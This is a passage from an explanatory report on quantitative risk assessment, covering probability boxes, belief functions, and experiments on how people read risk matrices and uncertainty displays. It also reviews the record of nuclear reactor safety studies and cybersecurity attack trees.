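The limits on a result are also only as reliable as the limits on its inputs. *QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) carries error bounds through attack-defense trees, which break an attack on a system into steps. Suppose an attack needs two independent steps, one with a 20% to 40% chance of success and the other with a 50% to 70% chance. The attack then has a 10% to 28% chance of success. If each input range has a 95% chance of being right, there is at least a 90% chance that both are right. With ten inputs, the chance that all are right is only guaranteed to be at least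 50%.

Assessors usually know more than two limits. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of bounds within which an imperfectly known probability distribution must lie. If F(x) is the probability that the quantity is at most x, then for every x

F₁(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F₂(x).

Suppose an assessor is sure that a data breach can't cost more than $50m, and gives a median of $1m and a 95th percentile of $10m, but won't commit to a shape for the distribution. The table compares the bounds these judgments imply with the lognormal distribution that has the same median and 95th percentile.

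| Loss from a breach | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $0.5m | 50% | 100% | 69% |
| Over $5m | 5% | 50% | 13% |
| Over $20m | 0 | 5% | 1.6% |

The mean loss could be anywhere from $0.95m to $7.5m. The upper limit comes from setting every loss as high as the percentiles allow: 50% × $1m + 45% × $10m + 5% × $50m.

P-boxes also let an analyst combine an interval with a distribution. Ferson multiplies an unknown number between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5. The chance that the product is below 1 could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, depending on the number. A simulation that treats the number as uniformly distributed gives a single answer of about 17%.

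### Belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a different kind of input. Instead of dividing the probability among single values, it gives portions of it, called masses, to whole sets of values. Suppose three experts each give only a range for the cost of a breach, and the analyst trusts them to different degrees:

| Range | Mass |
|---|---|
| $0.5m to $2m | 50% |
| $1m to $8m | 30% |
| $6m to $20m | 20% |

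The belief that the loss exceeds $5m is the total mass of the ranges that lie entirely above $5m, which is 20%. The plausibility is the total mass of the ranges that lie at least partly above $5m, which is 50%. Belief and plausibility are the lower and upper limits on the probability. Calculating them for every possible loss turns the masses into a p-box. Ferson and colleagues show that an analyst can always convert one form into the other, though not in a unique way.

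The theory also has rules for combining evidence from sources that conflict. Dempster's original rule multiplies the masses for each pair of sets from two sources, discards the pairs that don't overlap and rescales the rest to total 100%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that the result can be strange. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a fire started in the wiring, another is 99% sure that it was arson, and each gives the remaining 1% to a gas leak. Dempster's rule makes the gas leak certain, because it is the only cause that both consider possible. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys alternatives, including Yager's rule, which treats the conflicting 99.99% as ignorance about the cause instead of discarding it.

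### The case for bounds and the Bayesian reply

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya write in *Whereof one cannot speak* that a major criticism of probabilistic risk assessment is that the input distributions it needs are often unavailable. Ferson thinks it is improper for analysts to fill the gap with their own beliefs when the risk falls on the public. Two honest analysts may believe different things, and people who live near a factory have no reason to care about either one's beliefs rather than the evidence. Ferson calls the result of such an analysis "a formal calculation of suspicions". Scientists can instead set objective limits on what they don't know and keep subjective estimates for separate "what-if" calculations. Ferson concedes that this argument depends on treating probabilities as frequencies, a view that most probability theorists have abandoned.

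A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can reply that somebody still has to decide. Suppose the hospital knows only that the yearly chance of losing its patient-records system is between 1% and 24%. A standby that halves the chance would save between $14,000 and $342,000 a year. If it costs $300,000 a year, the bounds don't settle whether to buy it, and the hospital needs a further rule. One rule is to minimise the expected loss in the worst case. At a 24% chance, the hospital would lose $684,000 a year without the standby and $642,000 with it, including its price, so this rule favours buying. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Buying could turn out to be $286,000 worse than not buying, while not buying could turn out only $42,000 worse than buying, so this rule favours not buying. A single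 probability of failure would settle the choice, but the hospital can decide without one by adopting either rule.

The bounds may also be too wide to rank risks. If a breach has a mean loss between $0.95m and $7.5m and a fire has a mean loss of $3m, either could be the larger risk. Ferson could fairly answer that nobody knows which is larger, and that a precise ranking would hide this. But the bounds also depend on judgement. If the assessor had put the maximum cost of a breach at $500m instead of $50m, the upper limit on the mean would have risen from $7.5m to $30m. Experts tend to be overconfident about extremes, and a p-box treats the maximum as certain.

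Bayesians can also represent ignorance with further distributions. An analyst who suspects that a common cause drives the ten project costs might assign a 50% probability to all ten being equal and 50% to their being independent. The chance of a total above $8m is then 50% × 20% plus almost nothing, or about 10%, instead of one in 3,600. So the false confidence came from a choice of distribution that a more careful Bayesian could have avoided. The 50% is still a guess, but anyone can see it and try another value.

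Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, compares these methods for use in Swedish safety decisions and considers the Bayesian framework the most promising, because it has strong theoretical foundations and can analyse variability and ignorance separately. P-boxes combine the two and can't use information about correlations to narrow the bounds. Abrahamsson still recommends them as a simple check on a simulation, because if both lead to the same decision, the doubtful assumptions don't affect it.

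### Strength of knowledge

Aven accepts subjective probabilities but thinks they leave out part of the risk. Each one depends on background knowledge, including assumptions that may be wrong. In the 1970s, an analyst might have given a 1% probability that a diver working on offshore oil projects would develop health problems within 30 years, since nothing known at the time strongly suggested otherwise. That figure wouldn't have reflected how poorly people understood the danger, and many divers later became seriously ill.

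The actual risk assessment for the gas plant near Stavanger shows how much an assumption can matter. It assumed that if a passing ship hit a gas tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite immediately, so the analysts didn't consider a cloud of gas drifting towards the public. Aven cites a critic, Vinnem, who found no explanation of how such cold, heavy gas could ignite immediately and no test of what would happen if it didn't. When the contractor updated the study with the engineering details, the estimated frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people rose by a factor of 56. The operator had concluded from the calculated probabilities that the risk was acceptable, and the main report did not mention uncertainty.

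Aven argues in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* that a distribution over the probability itself would not solve this. An unknown frequency can have a distribution because it has a true value that the analyst doesn't know, but a subjective probability has no true value beyond the analyst's judgement, so Aven thinks uncertainty about it "has no meaning". Aven wants analysts to report their background knowledge along with the probability and to discuss, usually in words, what could make it misleading. In 2009, Roger Flage and Aven proposed a way to grade the strength of that knowledge. They consider it weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well.

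Analysts can include some of these doubts in the probability itself. Aven describes an offshore platform with a 10% probability of a leak if a new maintenance programme works. If the programme has a 20% chance of failing, and failure would raise the probability of a leak to 40%, the overall probability is 80% × 10% + 20% × 40% = 16%. Aven agrees that analysts should do this when they can, but says they can never remove every assumption.

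A grade of "weak" is a point rating, and it can't be combined arithmetically with a probability. Two managers could reasonably disagree about whether a 1% risk based on weak knowledge deserves more money than a 3% risk based on strong knowledge. The grade is more useful as a reason to investigate further, add a safety margin or choose a plan that is easy to reverse.

### Wrong models and missing scenarios

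The equations that connect the inputs can be wrong too. Ferson's example is the cancer risk from small doses of a chemical, which scientists usually have to estimate from the effects of large ones. Suppose one model predicts 200 deaths, and another, which assumes that doses below some threshold are safe, predicts none. An analyst who finds them equally credible can average them to get 100. That is the right expected value for comparing the benefit of a ban with its cost, but neither model predicts that number. Some critics think it is nonsense to average theories that can't both be true. Ferson also objects to weighting theories by their number of supporters or published papers.

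Aven allows weighted averages but expects analysts to normally show each model's result as well. A p-box can enclose the results of all the models without weights. Neither method covers a model that nobody has proposed. Aven opposes quantifying a model's error and says analysts should improve a model that isn't good enough. That is sound advice when there is time, but a town that has to approve a plant this year needs some idea of how wrong the current model could be. Comparing the model's past predictions with what happened, which Aven also supports, is the best available guide.

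The hardest problem is a scenario that isn't on the list, which Kaplan and Garrick put in their "other" category. Suppose similar plants have run for a total of 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. If the analyst started by treating every frequency of unlisted accidents as equally likely, there is a 95% chance that the true frequency is below about 0.3% a year. This is a weak limit if the listed accidents add up to only 0.01% a year, because unlisted accidents could still be 30 times as frequent.

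The evidence is also weaker than it looks because, as Kaplan and Garrick note, analysts would have added any unlisted accident to the list once it happened. The "other" category therefore always shows zero accidents, however often plants have had accidents their engineers didn't expect. A better method would be to count the accidents that were on no one's list when they happened. Three such accidents in 1,000 years would suggest a frequency of about 0.3% a year for another, even though all three are on the list today.

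Some critics use missing scenarios as an argument against nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the alternatives also have risks nobody has thought of, so an incomplete list doesn't by itself favour either choice. It could still favour the option that engineers have much more experience with. The National Academies conclude that standard quantitative methods can't capture these "unknown unknowns", and that assessors can deal with them only by detecting problems early and correcting them.

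### How much uncertainty should an analyst represent?

The National Academies found no guidelines on how detailed an uncertainty analysis should be and called this a critical issue. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of treatment and asks when the most thorough one is worth its cost. Here they are for a hypothetical ammonia tank near a school:

| Level | What the analyst finds | Example |
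|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard | The tank could leak |
| 1 | The worst case | The whole tank empties on a school day, with the wind blowing towards the school |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The largest leak that engineers think it reasonable to plan for |
| 3 | A best estimate | An average of 0.02 deaths a year |
| 4 | One risk curve | A chance of one in 1,000 per year of at least ten deaths, and similar figures for other numbers |
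| 5 | A family of risk curves | A 90% interval of one in 10,000 to one in 300 for that chance |

Identifying the hazard is enough if the company can cheaply replace the ammonia with something harmless, and knowing the worst case is enough if the company could tolerate it. But Abrahamsson, who describes the levels in detail, points out that one can always imagine something worse, such as a leak on the day of a school fair. Engineers therefore often use a plausible upper bound instead, which is the usual approach in fire safety.

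Upper bounds are a poor way to compare options, because nobody knows whether the engineers were equally cautious about each. Even if they were, upper bounds can rank the options wrongly. One design might kill at most 100 people and an average of 0.01 a year, while another kills at most 50 but an average of 0.02 a year. Best estimates, at level 3, rank these designs correctly by average deaths but don't show the chance of a disaster. A single risk curve does. Abrahamsson counts the single-curve level as the first that is quantitative risk analysis, and treats p-boxes as a special case of it.

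A family of curves is worth the extra work mainly when the decision-maker can buy more information, or when the same unknown affects many sites at once. If the school district could pay for a study of how ammonia spreads in the local wind, a level 5 analysis would show how much of the uncertainty the study might remove. This kind of analysis can take a lot of computing. In figures that Abrahamsson reproduces, an ordinary simulation takes 400 to 50,000 times the work of a single calculation, and a nested one takes the square of that. If a model takes a minute to run once, the smallest nested simulation would take 111 days.

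An analyst can start at level 0 and stop as soon as the remaining uncertainty couldn't change the decision.

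## Do people judge and decide better with numbers and ranges than with ratings?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan to topple Fidel Castro had about a 30% chance of working. Their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

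Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use this story to show the harm that vague words can do. "30%" would have helped Kennedy more only if the Joint Chiefs could judge such chances well enough for the number to be informative, and if Kennedy had understood it and let it affect his decision. Researchers have mostly studied judging, understanding and using probabilities separately, and success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

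### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

A common objection to numerical probabilities is that nobody can tell a 60% chance of a political event from a 70% one. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the tournaments where Chang and colleagues had tested training. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

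The team rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category, as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number, and measured how much less accurate the forecasts became. They tried this with two, three and seven categories. The two categories represented phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. The three represented low, moderate and high confidence, so every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The seven represented the lists of phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend, such as "very unlikely" and "almost certain". One of these lists has equal ranges, and an official list from 2015 has narrow ranges at the ends, such as 1% to 5% for "remote".

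The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, where a higher score means worse forecasts. Friedman and colleagues halve the score defined earlier, so a confident wrong forecast scores 1 instead of 2.

| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Seven categories (2015 list) | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
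| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236% | +562% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding, mainly on forecasts near 0 or 100%. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of p has an average score of p(1 − p), and rounding it to r adds (r − p)². Rounding 2% to 25% raises the average score from 0.020 to 0.073, while rounding 40% to 25% raises it only from 0.24 to 0.26. Some extreme questions also pull up the averages. Rounding to two categories raised the superforecasters' score by 562% on average, but by 142% on the median question.

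The evidence against ratings is weaker for most people. The average loss from rounding forecasts to seven equal categories was 1.9%, which wasn't statistically significant, although the median loss of 1.2% was. For forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, rounding slightly improved the median score, probably because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which each person's forecasts could be grouped without a detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged 11.3 for superforecasters, but they estimated by regression that it was between three and four for someone outside that group who was average in other respects, fewer than the five levels of a typical likelihood scale. The lower figure is probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect in someone who has answered few questions. The organisers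 randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of training and some to work in teams, and each raised the number by roughly half a category. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no significant difference, so there is little reason to excuse staff from giving percentages because they aren't mathematical.

Forecasters in the tournament answered in numbers, not words, so the study measures only the information lost by rounding. The loss in practice is probably larger, because a reader who doesn't know what range a phrase stands for can misread it as badly as Kennedy did. The forecasts also extended only 76 days ahead on average, whereas a risk register usually covers a year or more.

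Brier scores also barely change with errors that matter a great deal for rare disasters. Treating a 0.1% chance as 1% adds only 0.00008 to the average score, but if the loss is $50m, the same error raises the calculated expected loss from $50,000 to $500,000. A likelihood scale that seems harmless for political forecasts could therefore be far too coarse for assessing the risk of explosions.

### Ratings that cluster in the middle

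People may not pick the category that matches their judgement, although rounding assumes they do. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, looked for systematic errors in risk matrices from industry. They took their hypotheses from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research had shown that people's judgements of probability and value depart from objective figures in predictable ways. The industrial data showed signs of this: likelihood ratings gathered near the middle of the scale, consequence ratings were systematically too high, and there was a bias along the diagonal of the matrix.

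Hubbard found a similar pattern in information-technology projects, where 75% of the scores were 3 or 4. If both ratings in a five-by-five table were distributed this way and were independent, 56% of risks would fall in four of the 25 cells.

In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, a defence of the method, Talbot (2023) argues that recorded risks cluster near the middle of the scale because they belong there. A company facing likely catastrophes will have dealt with them or gone out of business, and nobody bothers to record unlikely, trivial risks. This is plausible, but a register full of 3s would look the same if the assessors were playing safe. A company could test the explanation by comparing its likelihood ratings with how often the events later happened.

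Even if Talbot is right, the clustering makes range compression worse. Asking for percentages won't stop people from choosing a safe middle answer, because they can write 50% as easily as a rating of 3. But a percentage is easier to check against what happens.

Assessors can also keep the matrix but mark an area on it instead of a point. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical one that shows an interval for each of the two ratings. The two methods produced systematically different answers, especially for probability, and answers also differed between occupations. These results don't show which method is more accurate.

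### Can people read a risk matrix?

Many people who use a matrix had no part in making it. The British government, for example, publishes one in its National Risk Register, which covers dangers such as floods and terrorist attacks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) used two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain to test how well the public understands such tables.

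The likelihood scale had five levels, from less than 0.2% to more than 25%, and each step multiplied the chance by five. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph. They answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely. They also answered 18 harder questions, such as which risk a council had reduced the most, that required them to understand the unequal steps.

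People could find information in the matrix but had trouble using it. With the ordinary matrix, they averaged 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions but only 7.6 out of 18 on the harder ones. The text group did not do significantly worse on the harder questions, averaging 7.2. Only the group given the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than the text group, and it averaged just 7.75.

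The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the scales. Half of the participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. They also put the explanation of the levels either in a separate key or directly on the axes or in the text. These are the average scores out of 18:

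| Format | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix, separate key | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary matrix, explanation on the axes | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Matrix with growing cells, separate key | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Matrix with growing cells, explanation on the axes | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Text, separate key | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Text with the explanation included | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Changing the labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, about 0.7 standard deviations, and most of the improvement remained when the team left out questions whose answers people could read directly from the new labels. Using a matrix instead of text made much less difference. On the harder questions, no format was significantly better than another after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, although both matrices did better than text when the basic questions were included. Moving the key had no overall effect.

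The better labels are close to a ratio scale, since a level labelled 125 is about 25 times as likely as one labelled 5. The experiment therefore gives some support to using real units, although no participant saw a dollar figure or a probability distribution. Even with the best format, people got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

The test was simpler than real use because each table had only one or two risks, but harder because most participants had never used a matrix. The 359 people in the second experiment who were familiar with matrices did comparatively well with the ordinary design. Sutherland and colleagues suggest training such people before introducing a new design.

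Numbers can also confuse people. In the first experiment, the team wrote chances as "1 in 500" and "1 in 100", a style that often leads people to misjudge which of two chances is larger. In the second, they wrote every chance out of 500. They also cite a survey in which only 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary scales. Analysts often draw loss exceedance curves on logarithmic scales, so a board may need help reading them.

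### Colours that affect choices

Suppose a town could reduce the yearly chance of a flood in one district from 20% to 4%, or of an equally harmful flood in another from 4% to 0.8%. The first project lowers the chance by 16 percentage points, five times as much as the second. But if every chance of 4% or more is rated red, the first flood stays red while the second changes to yellow, so the second project may look more successful.

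*Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments in which people chose between ways of reducing a risk or said how much they would pay for them. People tended to favour reductions that crossed a colour boundary, even when these were not the better choice. The effect appeared only, or more strongly, among people who were good with numbers, so hiring more numerate managers might not remove it.

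The evidence is preliminary because the effect was inconsistent at other levels of impact. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group that ran these experiments, still advises organisations to avoid colour in matrices meant to inform rather than persuade.

Some boundaries remain even without the matrix. The manufacturer's board accepts up to a 1.5% chance of losing over $10m, so managers might choose a control that cuts the chance from 1.6% to 1.4% over one that cuts a different risk by much more but leaves it above its limit. This could be reasonable if the limit marks the point where the company would go bankrupt. If the board just picked a round number, managers would be making the same mistake as when they choose a control because it moves a risk from red to yellow.

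### Catching a bus with a probability distribution

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked people online to decide when to leave for a bus, using screens modelled on a real transit app. The computer then drew an arrival time at random, and participants could earn more by spending less time at the stop. Some saw only a predicted arrival time, while others saw the uncertainty as text, an interval or one of several kinds of graph.

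The best display was a set of 50 dots on a timeline, each standing for a 2% chance that the bus would arrive at that time. A rider willing to accept a 10% chance of missing the bus could count five dots from the left and be at the stop by then. People with this display earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would expect to earn, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time (95% confidence interval: 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent.

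Graphs of the cumulative probability, which show the chance that the bus has arrived by each time, worked nearly as well. This is encouraging for loss exceedance curves, which are the same kind of graph turned upside down. Text, intervals and bell-shaped curves worked less well. The results for text depended on which probability it gave, probably because a message about the 80% point is little help to a rider who needs the 10% point.

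People's decisions also improved with practice. With the best displays, they improved by about 5 percentage points during the experiment, which is as large as the average advantage over the single predicted time. A board that sees a loss exceedance curve once a year gets much less practice than the participants did.

How a graph shows risk can also affect how cautious people are. In *Transparent Risks Revisited*, Matzen (2025) followed up an experiment in which people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map used transparency to show risk levels. Matzen found evidence that people associate darker areas with greater danger. A pale area can therefore look safe even if the key gives it a high probability.

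### Icy roads and trust in forecasts

Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 a night and failing to salt them before a freeze costs $5,000. Salting is then worth the money whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%. The road manager can't tell from a forecast low of 34°F whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) report three experiments in which people decided whether to salt roads on up to 120 simulated nights. Some participants saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw its uncertainty, a recommendation, or both. Participants learned the actual temperature after each decision and were paid according to how well they did.

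People who saw the uncertainty chose correctly more often, both when they should have salted and when they shouldn't have, though they still didn't make the best possible decisions. People given a recommendation without the uncertainty did no better than those given only the temperature, and adding a recommendation to the uncertainty didn't improve decisions further. If this is also true of managers, giving them a "high" rating with instructions to act is a poor substitute for telling them the chance of a loss.

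In these experiments, people trusted forecasts more when they included the uncertainty, contrary to the common worry that admitting uncertainty makes an expert look incompetent. When forecast errors grew, people became reluctant to salt the roads, but less so if they had seen the uncertainty. If the low turns out to be 30°F, someone who read "a 30% chance of freezing" has less reason to think the forecaster was wrong than someone who read "34°F". Fernandes and colleagues describe a similar result with bathroom scales, which people trusted more if they understood the daily fluctuations in their weight.

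In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied how many false alarms 354 students experienced in the salting game. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, their work suggests that a warning is most effective when it includes a probability.

A risk analyst can't count on the same reaction from a board. Weather forecasters can show that it freezes on about 30% of the nights when they give a 30% chance, but few analysts have such a record. A consultant whose intervals are far too narrow might also earn trust by seeming candid, at least until losses fall outside those intervals.

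### The practical defence of ratings

Few defenders of ratings claim that a matrix measures risk precisely. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, recommends matrices as a fast way to get people talking, keep a workshop focused and pick out the risks that deserve attention. Talbot argues that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk ranks third or fourth. Talbot helped to build a commercial program that produces risk matrices, but lists their faults and says that organisations should never use them on their own.

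Speed is a good argument for ratings. If a team has 40 risks to assess, rating them at ten minutes each takes a day. Asking careful questions about ranges, at two hours per risk, takes two weeks, and much of that time goes on risks that nobody would spend money to reduce. Talbot reports from experience that a list of several hundred risks usually shrinks to between 30 and 50 once someone combines the overlapping ones, and that dealing with the top ten properly tends to take care of the next 20.

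Screening by rating can miss a rare catastrophe, because a low overall rating can keep it from reaching the second stage. A careful team would therefore send every risk in the top impact category to that stage, however unlikely the risk is. The team could also ask for a rough range instead of each rating. Writing "$0.5m to $8m" needn't take much longer than writing "4", although people need some training before their ranges are wide enough.

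Talbot illustrates the value of discussion with a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. Assessors first judge it unlikely that anyone will slip and be hurt. They then find from the incident reports that this has happened more than seven times in ten years, and raise the likelihood to "possible". They also raise the consequence, because they realise that an internal committee would investigate an injury. The overall rating goes from "very low" to "low". Talbot adds that a plumber would cost so little that the company should hardly need a rating to decide to fix the pipe.

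The discussion clearly helped, since it led the assessors to check the records and think about side effects, but it would have helped just as much without a matrix. By the end, the assessors knew that somebody slips about 0.7 times a year, and they replaced this figure with a less informative word.

Talbot also points out that many critics attack badly designed matrices and vague risks. "Compromise of sensitive information", for example, could mean industrial espionage, a stolen briefcase or an email to the wrong person, and no method could give all of these a single sensible rating. A good entry names the cause, the event, the asset and the consequence. This advice is sound, and it applies equally when asking experts for a range.

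Talbot also thinks much of the criticism mistakes the matrix for a method of deciding how to spend money. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, the preferred practice in workplace safety is similarly to treat red and green cells as aids to a decision instead of fixed rules. But Talbot wants managers to use other tools alongside a matrix, including the expected monetary value of each measure. That calculation requires a probability and a sum of money, so someone has to estimate both before the company spends anything. On this account, managers use ratings to choose which risks to analyse and then use numbers to decide what to do about them, which is close to what many critics of matrices want.

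A matrix can also summarise numbers that have already been calculated. In *The risk matrix approach*, care professionals developing clinical guidelines used a matrix that showed the probability and impact of an intervention, based on modelled risk.

### Confidence is not evidence

Talbot also points out that many highly successful organisations use matrices, and found no evidence connecting their use with an organisation's chances of long-term survival. But many failed organisations used matrices too. If nearly every company in an industry uses one, comparing the survivors with the failures can't show whether it helped.

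Hubbard responds to satisfied users of any method that analysis can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. A team that has spent a day filling in a matrix will feel that it understands its risks better, and would probably feel this even if the ratings were random. Sutherland and colleagues found that people's preferences were a poor guide to how well a format worked. Participants generally preferred whichever format they had just used, and in the second experiment 42% preferred the labels from 1 to 5, while 35% preferred the labels that had produced much better answers.

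The same objection applies to simulation. A smooth curve based on 10,000 simulated years looks scientific, and directors may trust it more than a coloured table even if the analyst guessed every input. The experiments with buses and roads show that people can use good probabilities, but they don't show that a company can produce them. Fernandes and colleagues could give riders accurate probabilities because they drew each bus's arrival from a distribution they had built themselves.

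The tournament forecasts partly fill this gap by showing that people can produce informative probabilities for events a few months away. But no experiment described here follows the whole process from an assessor's estimate of a rare loss, through a simulation, to a manager's decision and its results.

A trial of the whole process would have to be very large. Suppose a bank assigns half of its branches to ratings and half to simulation, and that 2% of branches have a serious loss each year. Even if simulation halved this to 1%, the bank would need about 2,300 branch-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 branches in each group, the trial would take 77 years. The lack of such trials is therefore weak evidence for either side.

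As a smaller test, an organisation could check its staff's intervals against past projects. It could also give two groups of managers the same descriptions of past risks from many branches, with the outcomes removed. One group would use ratings and the other ranges, and each would spend an imaginary budget on safeguards. The organisation could then judge the quality of the decisions by comparing the losses each group's choices would have prevented, regardless of what the managers thought of the method.

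## How have these methods fared in reactor safety, cybersecurity and AI?

Without trials that follow an assessment from the first estimate to the final losses, the next best evidence is the record of fields that have used these methods. Nuclear engineers have used them for half a century, cybersecurity analysts for less time, and AI researchers have only begun. The main questions for each field are what analysts quantified, how they showed their uncertainty, what changed as a result, and whether events could have proved them wrong.

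### The 1975 reactor estimate

Before the Reactor Safety Study, estimates of accident probabilities differed widely. The American Nuclear Society recounts that Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, liked the plan to add up the probabilities of many chains of component failures, but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The study put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. *Nuclear Safety*, an engineering textbook, points out that this was higher than people had implicitly assumed. With roughly 500 reactors worldwide, that rate would mean one core melt every 40 years on average. According to the textbook, engineers realized from the figure that they had to consider severe accidents as well as the ones they had designed plants to withstand.

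In 1978, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but according to the Commission, it believed that the study's error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group also criticised the study's staff for evading some valid objections and found the text so unclear that outside reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning.

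A range can be clearly too narrow even when no one knows whether the estimate is too high or too low. If a valve fails twice in 1,000 tests, for example, an engineer doesn't have enough data to report its failure rate to within 10%, whether the true rate is higher or lower. Lewis made the same distinction on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, where he praised the study's methodology but said that it greatly understated its uncertainty.

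The Commission then disowned the study's executive summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission as saying that it no longer considered the estimate of the overall risk reliable.

The nuclear industry's researchers thought Lewis's criticism went too far. The 1981 paper *WASH-1400*, named after the study's report number, compared the study's predictions with reactors' operating record. It concluded that the study had not underestimated the core-melt probability and that the uncertainty needed widening by at most a factor of four. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis's main complaint.

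### Core melts since then

Worldwide accident records suggest a higher rate than the study's: about one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years would give that interval. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of four or more accidents in that many reactor-years would be 0.7%.

The study covered American plants, so this isn't a fair test of it. The reactor at Chernobyl, for example, had a very different design. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years and had one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the study's rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would be about 20%, so the record is compatible with the study. But a rate ten times as high would fit the record about equally well. With one accident, the 90%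 interval for the true rate runs from about one in 88,000 to one in 950.

The American record counts against the claim that the study was far too pessimistic. If the factor of 12 applied to core melts, the true rate would be one in 240,000, and the chance of at least one American core melt by now would be about 2%.

Counting accidents also involves judgement. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima in 2011 after the same tsunami, and an analyst could record this as one accident or three. Treating the meltdowns as three independent events would overstate the evidence they provide about the accident rate.

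Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider safety assessments weak at estimating the overall level of risk. They recommend combining these assessments with statistics on precursors, which are events that could have led to a core melt but didn't. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce ten precursors, each of which had a 1% chance of ending in a core melt. That suggests a rate of 0.1 core melts per 1,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000, even though none has occurred. Precursors provide far more data than core melts do, but the 1% usually has to come from a model of the plant.

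The study's account of how accidents happen was more accurate than its error bounds. It had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak and operator errors. An analysis can help engineers decide which equipment to replace first even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten.

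Nuclear regulators still use probabilistic risk assessment, but they limit its role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the method now plays a major part in its regulation, but it combines the probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement. Some countries also set numerical limits or targets for how often a reactor core may suffer damage.

### Attack trees with probabilities

In cybersecurity, an attack tree shows the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. *RISKEE* (Krisper, Dobaj and colleagues, 2019) combines such trees with the FAIR breakdown of risk into frequency and magnitude. Experts use distributions to estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much a successful attack costs. A simulation carries the attack frequencies forward through the tree to the loss, then assigns the loss back to every step.

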